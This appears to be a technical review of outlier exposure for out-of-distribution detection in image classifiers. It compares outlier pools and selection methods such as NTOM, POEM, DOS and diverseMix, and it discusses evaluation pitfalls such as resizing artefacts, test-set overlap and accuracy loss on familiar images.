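Changing the pool can have a larger effect than any of these methods. On CIFAR-100, switching from TI-300K to ImageNet-RC cut standard OE's miss rate from 47.1% to 10.0%, although traces of resizing may account for part of the drop. DAL's miss rate was still 29.68% with all of Tiny Images available. The networks and tests differ, but a builder who can choose between pools should compare them before widening either one.

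When the builder knows what the pool is missing, a few hundred real examples are likely to be more useful than mixed or transformed outliers. Blending photographs or altering their pixels won't produce a scanned page or a line drawing. For inputs close to the known classes, neighbouring categories are a safer choice than blends, because diverseMix didn't improve detection of such inputs on ImageNet-200.

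Widening makes most sense when the pool is fixed, for example because only a few kinds of outlier exist in the right format. Yao and colleagues found that diverseMix kept its lead over other methods as they cut the pool from 1,000 classes to 100. It also adds only about 10% to training time, so it's a reasonable method to try first. A builder could start with random weights from Beta(2, 2), which need no scores or temperature, and add the adaptive weights only if they improve detection on outside validation images. If most adaptive weights are below 0.05 or above 0.95, the temperature is too low for any real blending.

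The pool has to be clean before any of these methods is used. If 2% of its images show known classes, about 4% of randomly paired blends will contain one, and diverseMix then gives that image the larger share because the model scores it as more like the known classes. DivOE and DAL would push it further towards the classes it already belongs to. DOE has the same weakness, since it also looks for cases where the model does badly on the outliers.

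## Choosing between random, hard and clustered selection

A fair comparison of selection methods keeps everything else the same, including the pool, the loss and the network. Jiang and colleagues came closest to this when they trained the same networks with random outliers, with NTOM's greedy selection and with DOS, which takes the hardest outlier from each cluster. They designed DOS and ran the other methods themselves with default settings. Miss rates below are FPR95, with ID as the positive class.

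### Results with the same pool and loss

The "ImageNet-10" rows use ten known ImageNet classes and take outliers from the other 990.

| Known classes | Pool | Loss | Random | Greedy (NTOM) | POEM | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TI-300K | Reject class | 39.9 | 50.2 | – | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | Reject class | 7.6 | 8.0 | – | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-10 | Other 990 classes | Reject class | 28.48 | 52.55 | – | 20.71 |
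| ImageNet-10, with CLIP | Other 990 classes | Reject class | 5.66 | 7.44 | – | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | TI-300K | Energy margin | 37.72 | 84.68 | 55.74 | 29.43 |

DOS beat random selection in every row, and greedy selection did worse than random selection in every row, although the gap with ImageNet-RC is too small to matter. Jiang and colleagues report the variation between runs only for DOS. If random selection varies about as much, the gains from DOS in the first three rows are all more than ten standard errors, so chance can't explain them, though more careful tuning of DOS than of its rivals could.

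The average for TI-300K hides large differences between test collections:

| Test images | Random | Greedy (NTOM) | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 27.8 | 28.4 | 13.1 |
| Cropped LSUN | 28.5 | 36.5 | 20.0 |
| Textures | 47.7 | 52.5 | 34.9 |
| Places365 | 54.9 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Resized LSUN | 38.1 | 59.9 | 8.2 |
| iSUN | 42.2 | 62.7 | 10.3 |

DOS gains most on resized LSUN and iSUN, where a detector may be responding partly to traces of resizing. Without those two collections, DOS's lead is halved, and it misses 31.9% on average against 39.7% for random selection. DOS did worse than random selection on Places365, but with ImageNet-RC as the pool it missed only 12.7% of Places365, against 23.9% for random selection. When the unfamiliar inputs are ordinary scenes, DOS therefore may not help with every pool.

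Changing the loss can achieve much of what selection does. On ImageNet-10, DOS leads random selection with the reject class by 7.8 points, but it leads the best random method, OE with the uniform target (which missed 23.78%), by only 3.1. With CLIP, the same two leads are 2.3 and 0.7 points. A second loss with random outliers is worth trying before adding a selection method.

### POEM's result with TI-300K

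With TI-300K as the outlier dataset, POEM, which picks outliers near a randomly drawn boundary, missed 55.74% of unfamiliar images, far more than random selection with the same energy loss. Its accuracy on familiar images fell to 63.4%, from 75.6% with ordinary training. The energy loss caused part of that drop, since random selection with the same loss reached only 68.7%. With ImageNet-RC, POEM and random selection were almost equally accurate (72.4% and 72.7%).

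A classifier that loses 12 points of accuracy was probably trained with unsuitable settings. By default, POEM draws 400,000 candidates per epoch, but TI-300K has only 300,000 images, so POEM would score the whole pool every epoch. With ImageNet-RC, it scores a different third each time. The margins or the loss weight may also have needed adjusting.

POEM can work well with thumbnails from this source. When Ming and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with the full Tiny Images collection, it missed 1.56%, against 3.27% for NTOM and 3.38% for random selection with the energy loss. The known classes and the pool size both differ, so this doesn't show what a well-tuned POEM would achieve on CIFAR-100 with TI-300K. But the 55.74% suggests a failed configuration as much as a weak method, and a builder who saw such an accuracy drop would change the settings before judging the selection.

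### Does greedy selection beat random selection?

Chen and colleagues, who introduced NTOM, reported that its miss rate on CIFAR-100 was 12.3 points lower than standard OE's, but the two methods use different losses. The closest random method they tested is SOFL, which also trains with reject classes, and NTOM's miss rate is only 6.4 points lower than SOFL's. That comparison isn't exact either, because SOFL uses ten reject classes on CIFAR-100 and trains on five outliers per labelled image, while NTOM trains on two.

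The table shows this result alongside those of three later papers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, by Yao and colleagues, introduced the blending method diverseMix.

| Source | Known classes | Pool | Random method | Random | NTOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | SOFL | 2.78 | 1.87 |
| Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | SOFL | 5.41 | 4.38 |
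| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | Energy margin | 5.43 | 4.00 |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | SOFL | 43.36 | 36.94 |
| Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | SOFL | 19.32 | 19.96 |
| Yao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | Energy margin | 16.30 | 18.77 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | One reject class | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | TI-300K | One reject class | 39.9 | 50.2 |
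| Jiang and colleagues | ImageNet-10 | Other 990 classes | One reject class | 28.48 | 52.55 |

Greedy selection won by about one point in all three comparisons on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it won only in the paper that introduced it. The later comparisons are not fully neutral, because each group was promoting a newer method and had little reason to tune NTOM carefully. The groups also overlap, because Yixuan Li co-wrote the NTOM paper, the POEM paper by Ming and colleagues, and the paper that introduced the energy margin. Results on unbalanced data also conflict.

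**Near-duplicates.** Familiar images left in the pool, which Chen and colleagues blamed for poor results with the hardest outliers, can't easily explain the result on ImageNet-10. Greedy selection did 24 points worse than random there, even though the outliers come from classes outside the ten known ones. Some photographs labelled with another class may also show a familiar object, but probably too few to cause a gap this large. TI-300K is supposed to exclude CIFAR's classes too.

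The best value of q, the share of the hardest candidates that NTOM skips, depends on the pool. When Ming and colleagues raised q from 0 to 0.125 with ImageNet-RC, NTOM's miss rate rose from 4.38% to 7.21% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.96% to 23.06% on CIFAR-100. With Tiny Images, the same change had lowered ATOM's miss rate on CIFAR-100 by 17 points. A poor choice of q could therefore explain the whole 10-point loss with TI-300K.

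Jiang and colleagues don't state which q they used. The published default for CIFAR-100 is 0.5. When selecting 50,000 images from 300,000 candidates, that setting would skip the hardest 150,000 and take the next 50,000, so it would hardly test hard outliers. Setting q = 0 would select the hardest 50,000. Neither value was tuned for TI-300K, so the 50.2% is weak evidence against greedy selection with a well-chosen q.

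The ImageNet-10 results better fit the explanation that greedy selection picks too few kinds of outlier. Greedy selection missed 59.10% of textures, compared with 23.97% for random selection, and 61.75% of the plants and animals in iNaturalist, compared with 29.05%. On the two scene collections, the gap was only about 14 points. One would expect such uneven losses if the hardest outliers didn't cover some kinds of content.

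NTOM's improvement with a larger pool suggests the same thing. A quarter of this pool holds fewer images than NTOM's default of 400,000 candidates, so NTOM selects from the same images in every epoch, whereas with the full pool it selects from a new sample each time.

On ImageNet-10, greedy selection had a much higher miss rate than random selection, but its AUROC was only about one point lower (94.62% against 95.75%). To see how this can happen, suppose a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly, except that a share s of the familiar images get the same scores as unfamiliar ones. To accept 95% of familiar images, the detector must accept some of that group, so it misses a fraction (s − 5%)/s of the unfamiliar images. Its AUROC is 1 − s/2.

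If s is 10%, the miss rate is 50% and the AUROC is 95%, close to the results for greedy selection. If s is 7%, the miss rate is about 29% and the AUROC about 96.5%, close to the results for random selection. The whole difference could therefore come from an extra 3% of familiar images that the classifier has learned to reject, perhaps because they resemble the hardest outliers. That is about 15 images if the familiar test images are ImageNet's standard validation set, with 50 per class. In this model, if rejecting 10% of familiar images were acceptable, either method would miss almost no outliers.

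With the energy margin loss and TI-300K, greedy selection missed 84.68% and had an AUROC of 52.44%, barely better than chance. A network trained without any outliers did better, missing 72.4% with an AUROC of 81.9%. The form of the loss may have made training unstable. The reject-class gradient on an outlier can't exceed 1, but the energy penalty grows with the square of the distance from the limit, so an outlier ten units beyond it has a penalty of 100 and, at the usual weight of 0.1, a gradient of 2. Greedy selection fills each batch with the outliers that have the largest penalties, whereas a random batch includes many with none. This result is a good reason to avoid combining greedy selection with the energy margin at untested settings, but it is weak evidence about greedy selection in general.

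The skip setting seems the most likely cause of the loss with TI-300K, and narrow coverage or rejected familiar images the most likely cause on ImageNet-10. Running NTOM with several values of q on each pool would settle much of the dispute. Until then, greedy selection is reasonable only for someone who can tune q on outside validation images.

### Comparing DOS with diverseMix

Yao and colleagues didn't test DOS against diverseMix, and comparing the raw miss rates from the two papers is unreliable because their baselines differ so much. On CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC, random selection with the energy margin had a miss rate of 9.4% in the DOS paper, 16.30% in the diverseMix paper and 19.25% in the POEM paper. That difference of almost ten points is larger than the gain from any selection method with this pool.

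Comparing each method with the random baseline from the same group is somewhat fairer. DOS reduced misses by 58%, diverseMix by 48%, and POEM by 21% in its own paper and 27% in the DOS paper. DOS used the reject class and the others used the energy margin, so 58% and 48% are too close to rank DOS and diverseMix. Comparing random baselines also weakens the case for POEM. Its 15.14% is clearly better than the 19.25% its own paper reported for random outliers, but only slightly better than the 16.30% that Yao and colleagues got from random outliers, a difference of little more than one standard error.

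A builder could also combine the two methods by choosing varied hard outliers with DOS and then blending them. Neither paper tests this. Blending might move the selected images away from the boundary, so the combination would need to be compared with each method alone.

Compute costs are easier to compare because Yao and colleagues measured most of the methods on the same task, CIFAR-100.

| Method | Training time (hours) | GPU memory (GB) |
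|---|---|---|
| Random, energy margin | 1.99 | 13.0 |
| diverseMix | 2.20 | 13.2 |
| NTOM | 2.51 | 15.5 |
| POEM | 8.47 | 19.9 |

In the POEM paper's timings, POEM took only about twice as long as random selection, so the fourfold difference here may depend on the implementation. DOS isn't in the table, and the extra computation it needs depends heavily on the pool's size.

### Which method to start with

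Random selection is the natural baseline in every situation below because it takes the least time, has no selection settings to get wrong, and shows whether a more complicated method is worth keeping. The largest gap in the evidence is on near OOD, since none of the same-pool comparisons between random selection, NTOM, POEM and DOS reports a separate result for it.

| Situation | Where to start | Strength of the evidence |
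|---|---|---|
| Large, varied and clean pool | Random, then DOS if accuracy holds | Moderate. DOS won all five tests with the same pool and loss, but its designers ran them, and Sharifi and colleagues measured large accuracy losses with DOS |
| Pool barely larger than the number of outliers used per epoch | Random | Mostly arithmetic: any method would select nearly the same images |
| Many images but few kinds | A second source, or diverseMix | Moderate. In tests by Yao and colleagues, every method got worse as the number of outlier classes fell, and diverseMix stayed ahead |
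| Known classes still in the pool | Clean the pool, then random | Good that random selection tolerates light contamination, from tests by Fukuda and Aizawa; indirect that greedy selection suffers more |
| Little time for tuning | Random, with two different losses | Fairly good. On ImageNet-10, a change of loss closed more than half of the gap to DOS |
| Short fine-tuning of a pretrained model | OE with random outliers | Weak. In one ten-epoch test with CLIP, DOS was 0.7 points better |
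| Far inputs, such as textures or noise | Random or DOS | Moderate. Greedy selection did badly on textures in one large test, and the 2018 weighting test found a small loss on noise |
| Near inputs | Random, with neighbouring categories added to the pool | Weak. The advice rests on tests of different pools, not of selection methods |
| Images that an attacker has altered | ATOM, with q tuned | Moderate for mild attacks. Chen and colleagues found that mining more than halved misses on CIFAR-10, but stronger attacks still succeed |

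## Testing whether the chosen outliers helped

A lower miss rate can come from better outliers, a lucky random seed, a retuned setting or a test set that happens to resemble the outlier pool. To tell these causes apart, a builder has to compare models that differ only in their outliers and keep the final test images out of every earlier decision.

### Tuning without the test images

Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ, the weight of the outliers in the loss, using synthetic validation outliers. One kind was uniform random noise. They made the rest from familiar images by averaging two images, cutting an image into 16 squares and shuffling them, adding speckles, or shifting and inverting the colour channels. The final tests used different outliers, although some were also random noise. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with Liang, Li and Srikant's *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution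 Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN and tuned it separately for each source of test outliers.

Altered images are good enough for setting λ, but they are a weak basis for choosing a pool. A pool that teaches a classifier to reject images with shuffled squares may not teach it to reject photographs of foxes. Chen and colleagues set ATOM's q using images held out from the pool, but comparing pools this way would test each one on images like its own. The validation images used to choose between pools should be real photographs from other collections, some near the in-distribution data and some far from it.

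Small validation sets can't reliably detect small differences in miss rate. With 1,000 outliers and a miss rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. With 10,000 outliers, it is 0.4 points. The threshold is also uncertain. If it is set to accept 95% of 1,000 familiar images, the share of new familiar images it accepts will typically be within about 0.7 points of 95%.

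### The comparison to run

1. Fix the network, the training schedule, the loss, the OOD score and the preprocessing.
2. Train one version without outliers, one with random outliers from the chosen pool, one with the chosen selection method, and the same two outlier versions with a second pool.
3. Repeat each version with at least three seeds, and draw new outliers each time.
4. Set each threshold on held-out familiar images, then measure near and far validation outliers separately.
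5. Record accuracy on familiar images, including some taken under changed conditions.
6. Once every choice is final, run the test sets and report each one, with the positive class stated.

The first step matters because other changes can affect results as much as the outlier pool does. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from the start instead of fine-tuning it, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 9.50% to 6.15%, and classification error fell from 5.27% to 4.26%. On Places365, they changed only the score of an already trained network, from the largest softmax probability to the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, and the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 28.21% to 19.58%.

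Three seeds per version are a minimum. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a one-point difference between two versions is only 1.5 standard errors with three runs each. It is 2.8 standard errors with ten runs each, the number Hendrycks and colleagues averaged.

The second pool shows whether a selection method's gain depends on one source of images. Settings such as q need retuning for the second pool. Otherwise, the method may fail there only because its settings suit the first pool.

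### Near and far results

The average over many test sets can improve greatly even if detection of near outliers does not. The table shows the percentage of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers in the 2018 experiments, which treated OOD as the positive class. Places69 contains 69 scene types that are not in Places365.

| Known classes | Near test | Near, no outliers | Near, OE | All tests, no outliers | All tests, OE |
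|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Places365 | Places69 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

For Places365, OE more than halved the average false-alarm rate, to 28.2%, but did not lower the rate for unfamiliar scenes. Much of the improvement came from easy inputs, with false alarms falling from 73.7% to 0.1% on computer-drawn blobs and from 59.1% to 0.0% on icons. Someone building a system that will encounter new kinds of scene would therefore learn almost nothing useful from the average.

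### Overlap between the pool and the test sets

If an outlier pool shares images or categories with the test set, the test can overstate how well the pool works. Suppose the pool covers the categories of 30% of the test images, and the detector misses none of those images but misses 40% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 28%, which is lower than the 40% miss rate on categories outside the pool. Computing the rate separately for each group shows the difference.

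Removing duplicates still leaves other pictures of the same classes. Some of the CIFAR-10 classifier's gain on near outliers in the table above may therefore come from pictures of CIFAR-100's classes in Tiny Images. But overlap doesn't guarantee a gain. Tiny Images also contains CIFAR-10's classes, and the CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detecting them as outliers.

Lunardi and colleagues apply a strict partition in their May 2026 benchmark of 158 time-series datasets. Each dataset takes a turn as the familiar data. Near OOD data are the same type of measurement, such as another set of electrocardiograms, and far OOD data are a different type. The training outliers always come from the opposite group to the test data. The reason is that a model trained on outliers from a test dataset could memorise that dataset's peculiarities, and its score would then say little about new sources.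 (Lunardi and colleagues describe the original method as permitting such overlap, but Hendrycks and colleagues kept their outliers separate from the test data.)

Under this rule, outliers helped much less than usual. With the benchmark's own training method, the share of near series missed on multi-variable data fell from 6.05% to 4.94%, but the share of far series missed rose from 3.30% to 4.21%. Five of the six groups of far data improved slightly, while the sixth, a mixture of the less common types, rose from 1.32% to 5.55%. On single-variable data, near results improved by a third of a point, but the F1 score for classifying familiar series, which combines precision and recall, fell much more, from 82.53 to 79.14.

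Standard OE did worse still, missing 72.59% of near single-variable series, while softmax confidence without any outliers missed 66.99%. Lunardi and colleagues didn't run a version with overlap, and sensor readings differ from photographs in many other ways, so the partition may not be the main cause.

The partition prevents builders from testing whether training on near outliers helps detect near inputs, which is often what they most want to know. They can split the neighbouring categories instead. With ten neighbouring leaf diseases, for example, six could go into training, two into validation and two into the final test. Rotating the groups would show how much the result depends on the split.

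### Shared image processing

An outlier pool and a test set that share no categories may still have gone through similar processing. Jiang and colleagues tested six methods trained on ImageNet-RC (OE, the energy margin, the reject class with random outliers, NTOM, POEM and DOS). The methods missed at most 0.1% of the resized LSUN and iSUN images, but between 12.7% and 30.9% of the Places365 images. All three test sets show scenes, so the gap may come from processing rather than subject matter.

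Liang, Li and Srikant made the two LSUN test sets in 2017 from the same 10,000 scenes, one by resizing each image to 32 × 32 pixels and the other by cropping a random patch of that size. *CSI* (2020) traces artificial noise in the resized images to faulty image operations, and reports that simple image statistics are enough to detect these images. Tack and colleagues, who wrote *CSI*, released corrected versions of the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also reports unintended artefacts in the resized files.

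*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) has the most direct experiment. It compares detectors on the same 10,000 LSUN images shrunk in different ways. Nearest-neighbour shrinking keeps one pixel from each area, which leaves jagged edges, while bilinear shrinking blends neighbouring pixels. The table shows the percentage of images missed, with in-distribution (ID) as the positive class. The Gram matrices method checks for unusual correlations between a network's features, and AMP is the paper's own method.

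| Detector | CIFAR-10, nearest | CIFAR-10, bilinear | CIFAR-100, nearest | CIFAR-100, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 41.5 | 47.8 | 69.0 | 80.0 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 52.4 | 84.9 |
| Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 38.7 | 78.1 |
| AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 75.4 |

The content is identical in every column, so the shrinking method alone can turn a nearly perfect detector into a poor one. Two other smooth methods gave results close to those from bilinear shrinking. The size of the effect depends on the detector. For example, softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 changed by only about six points.

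The problem also affects larger images. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank web photographs to 224 × 224, enlarged them again and kept only the difference from the original. A network trained on these differences identified an image's source collection 88.46% of the time, compared with 84.21% for a network trained on the ordinary photographs. The paper attributes this to resizing, but the difference images also contain the originals' fine detail, so sharpness or camera quality could also help identify the source.

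These studies establish that the test files contain artefacts and that artefacts can make a detector look much better. They don't establish why the six methods trained on ImageNet-RC missed almost nothing, because none of the studies tested a detector trained on that pool. Two facts complicate the explanation:

- The six methods also missed at most 0.6% of the *cropped* LSUN images, which were never shrunk. ImageNet-RC consists of crops from shrunken images, so shared cropping could be involved as well.
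- Resized LSUN can be easy without any outliers. In tests by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ODIN missed 3.29% of it and 43.84% of Places365. The artefacts could therefore help a detector even if the pool didn't share them.

A fairly simple experiment would settle most of this by testing one detector, trained on ImageNet-RC, on the original resized LSUN, the corrected version, and new versions made with each shrinking method. If the miss rate rose from zero to roughly its level on Places365, artefacts would be the main cause.

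*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* also gives results on the benchmark that Peng and colleagues used, which removes resizing artefacts, and OE's advantage nearly disappears there. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and Tiny ImageNet as the pool, OE missed 80.06% of the test outliers, while the energy score without outlier training missed 81.66% and had a slightly higher AUROC. However, that pool also contains known classes, so removing the artefacts can't fully explain why OE's advantage shrank.

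### How two test sets change an average

A test set is saturated when a detector misses nothing in it, so it can no longer show improvement. The resized LSUN and iSUN sets are saturated when those six methods use ImageNet-RC but not when they use TI-300K, so including these sets distorts comparisons between the two pools. The table shows the CIFAR-100 results of Jiang and colleagues in percent missed, and its four-set averages leave out both resized sets.

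| Selection method | Six sets, TI-300K | Six sets, ImageNet-RC | Gain | Four sets, TI-300K | Four sets, ImageNet-RC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest outliers (NTOM) | 50.2 | 8.0 | 42 | 44.6 | 12.0 | 33 |
| Hardest in each cluster (DOS) | 24.4 | 3.2 | 21 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 27 |

On the four test sets without resized images, a better pool improves NTOM by 33 points and DOS by 27. Over all six sets, it seems to help NTOM twice as much as DOS, because NTOM had far more to gain on the two resized sets. With TI-300K, NTOM missed about 60% of the resized images and DOS missed about 10%.

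If both methods already miss nothing on the two sets, removing those sets widens the average gap between the methods, because the average no longer includes two zeros. With ImageNet-RC, DOS beats random outliers by 4.4 points over six sets and by 6.6 over the remaining four. The relative reduction is 58% in both cases.

Resizing artefacts in the test sets can also help the baseline, which makes the auxiliary outliers look less useful than they are. Over six test sets, OE with TI-300K missed 47.1% of test outliers, and a Mahalanobis score, which uses feature distances and no auxiliary outliers, missed 49.4%. But the Mahalanobis score missed only about 23% on the two resized sets and 94.2% on Places365. Over the four sets that were not resized, it missed 62.3%, while OE still missed 47.1%.

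It's best to decide which sets to leave out before seeing the results, and to publish the averages both with and without them. Otherwise a builder could drop whichever sets make the favoured pool look worst.

### The cost on familiar images

OE doesn't always lower accuracy on ordinary familiar images. In tests by Chen and colleagues with Tiny Images, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.39% to 94.79%. It also raised the share of familiar images that the system both accepted and classified correctly, from 91.76% to 91.86%. This combined figure is worth reporting because it reflects what users experience.

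Images taken under changed conditions are a harder test. In July 2025, Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 classifiers of CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one with TIN-597 as outliers. Both trained for 100 epochs with three seeds. The outlier loss had a weight of 0.5, and each batch had 128 labelled images and 256 outliers. They tested detection on six collections of new classes and accuracy on three collections of familiar ones:

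- **STL-9**, the nine classes of the photograph collection STL-10 that also occur in CIFAR-10
- **CINIC-10**, a larger collection with CIFAR-10's classes
- **CIFAR-10-C**, CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression

OE improved detection on most datasets of new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues conclude that builders must choose deliberately between detecting unfamiliar inputs and handling altered versions of familiar ones. A medical classifier, for example, should usually handle scans from another hospital rather than become unsure about all of them.

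The result is a serious warning, but it covers only one pool and one outlier weight. Chen and colleagues used the same weight and the same two outliers per labelled image, and their accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall. But they used a different network and a different pool, and the pool may matter here. TIN-597 comes from ImageNet, as do STL-10's labelled images and most of CINIC-10's. A classifier that had learned to give low-confidence predictions for anything resembling a shrunken ImageNet photograph would do badly on both test sets. That wouldn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images come from CIFAR. Repeating the experiment with a pool from another source would show how much of the loss in accuracy is specific to TIN-597.

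The practical harm also depends on whether the detector rejects the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 foggy familiar images right without OE and 700 with it. People have more images to check if the detector rejects most of the additional errors, while the system gives more wrong answers if it accepts them. The test should therefore count three outcomes for altered familiar images: accepted and right, accepted and wrong, and rejected.

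### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Good far but poor near detection | The pool has few neighbouring categories, or easy tests dominate the average | Add neighbouring categories and test on others held out from training |
| Good near but poor far detection | Selection concentrates on a few kinds of hard outlier | Mix in random outliers, drawings and noise; try another OOD score on the same network |
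| Falling accuracy on ordinary familiar images | Known classes in the pool, too large an outlier weight, or unsuitable loss settings | Inspect the outliers that look most familiar; lower λ; try another loss |
| Falling accuracy only under changed conditions | The classifier has learned to be unsure about unusual image quality | Test damaged familiar images and familiar images from another source; try a second pool |
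| Gains that vanish with another pool | Settings tuned to the first pool, or overlap between that pool and the tests | Retune on outside validation images; score overlapping categories separately |
| Almost no misses on one collection but many on a similar one | Artefacts in the test files, or processing shared with the pool | Rebuild the test set with another resizing method; report the average with and without it |
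| Outlier loss close to zero after the first few batches | A giveaway cue, such as blur or compression | Train a weak classifier on simple image statistics |
| Good validation results but poor test results | Validation images from the pool itself, or too many settings tried on a small set | Use other collections for validation; try fewer settings |
| High AUROC but poor FPR95 | The detector gives a small share of familiar images very high OOD scores | Look at those images; compare several thresholds |
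| Rankings that change between seeds | Differences smaller than the variation between runs | Add runs and report standard errors |
| A large lead over a published figure | A different positive class, pool or network | Rerun the older method in the same set-up |
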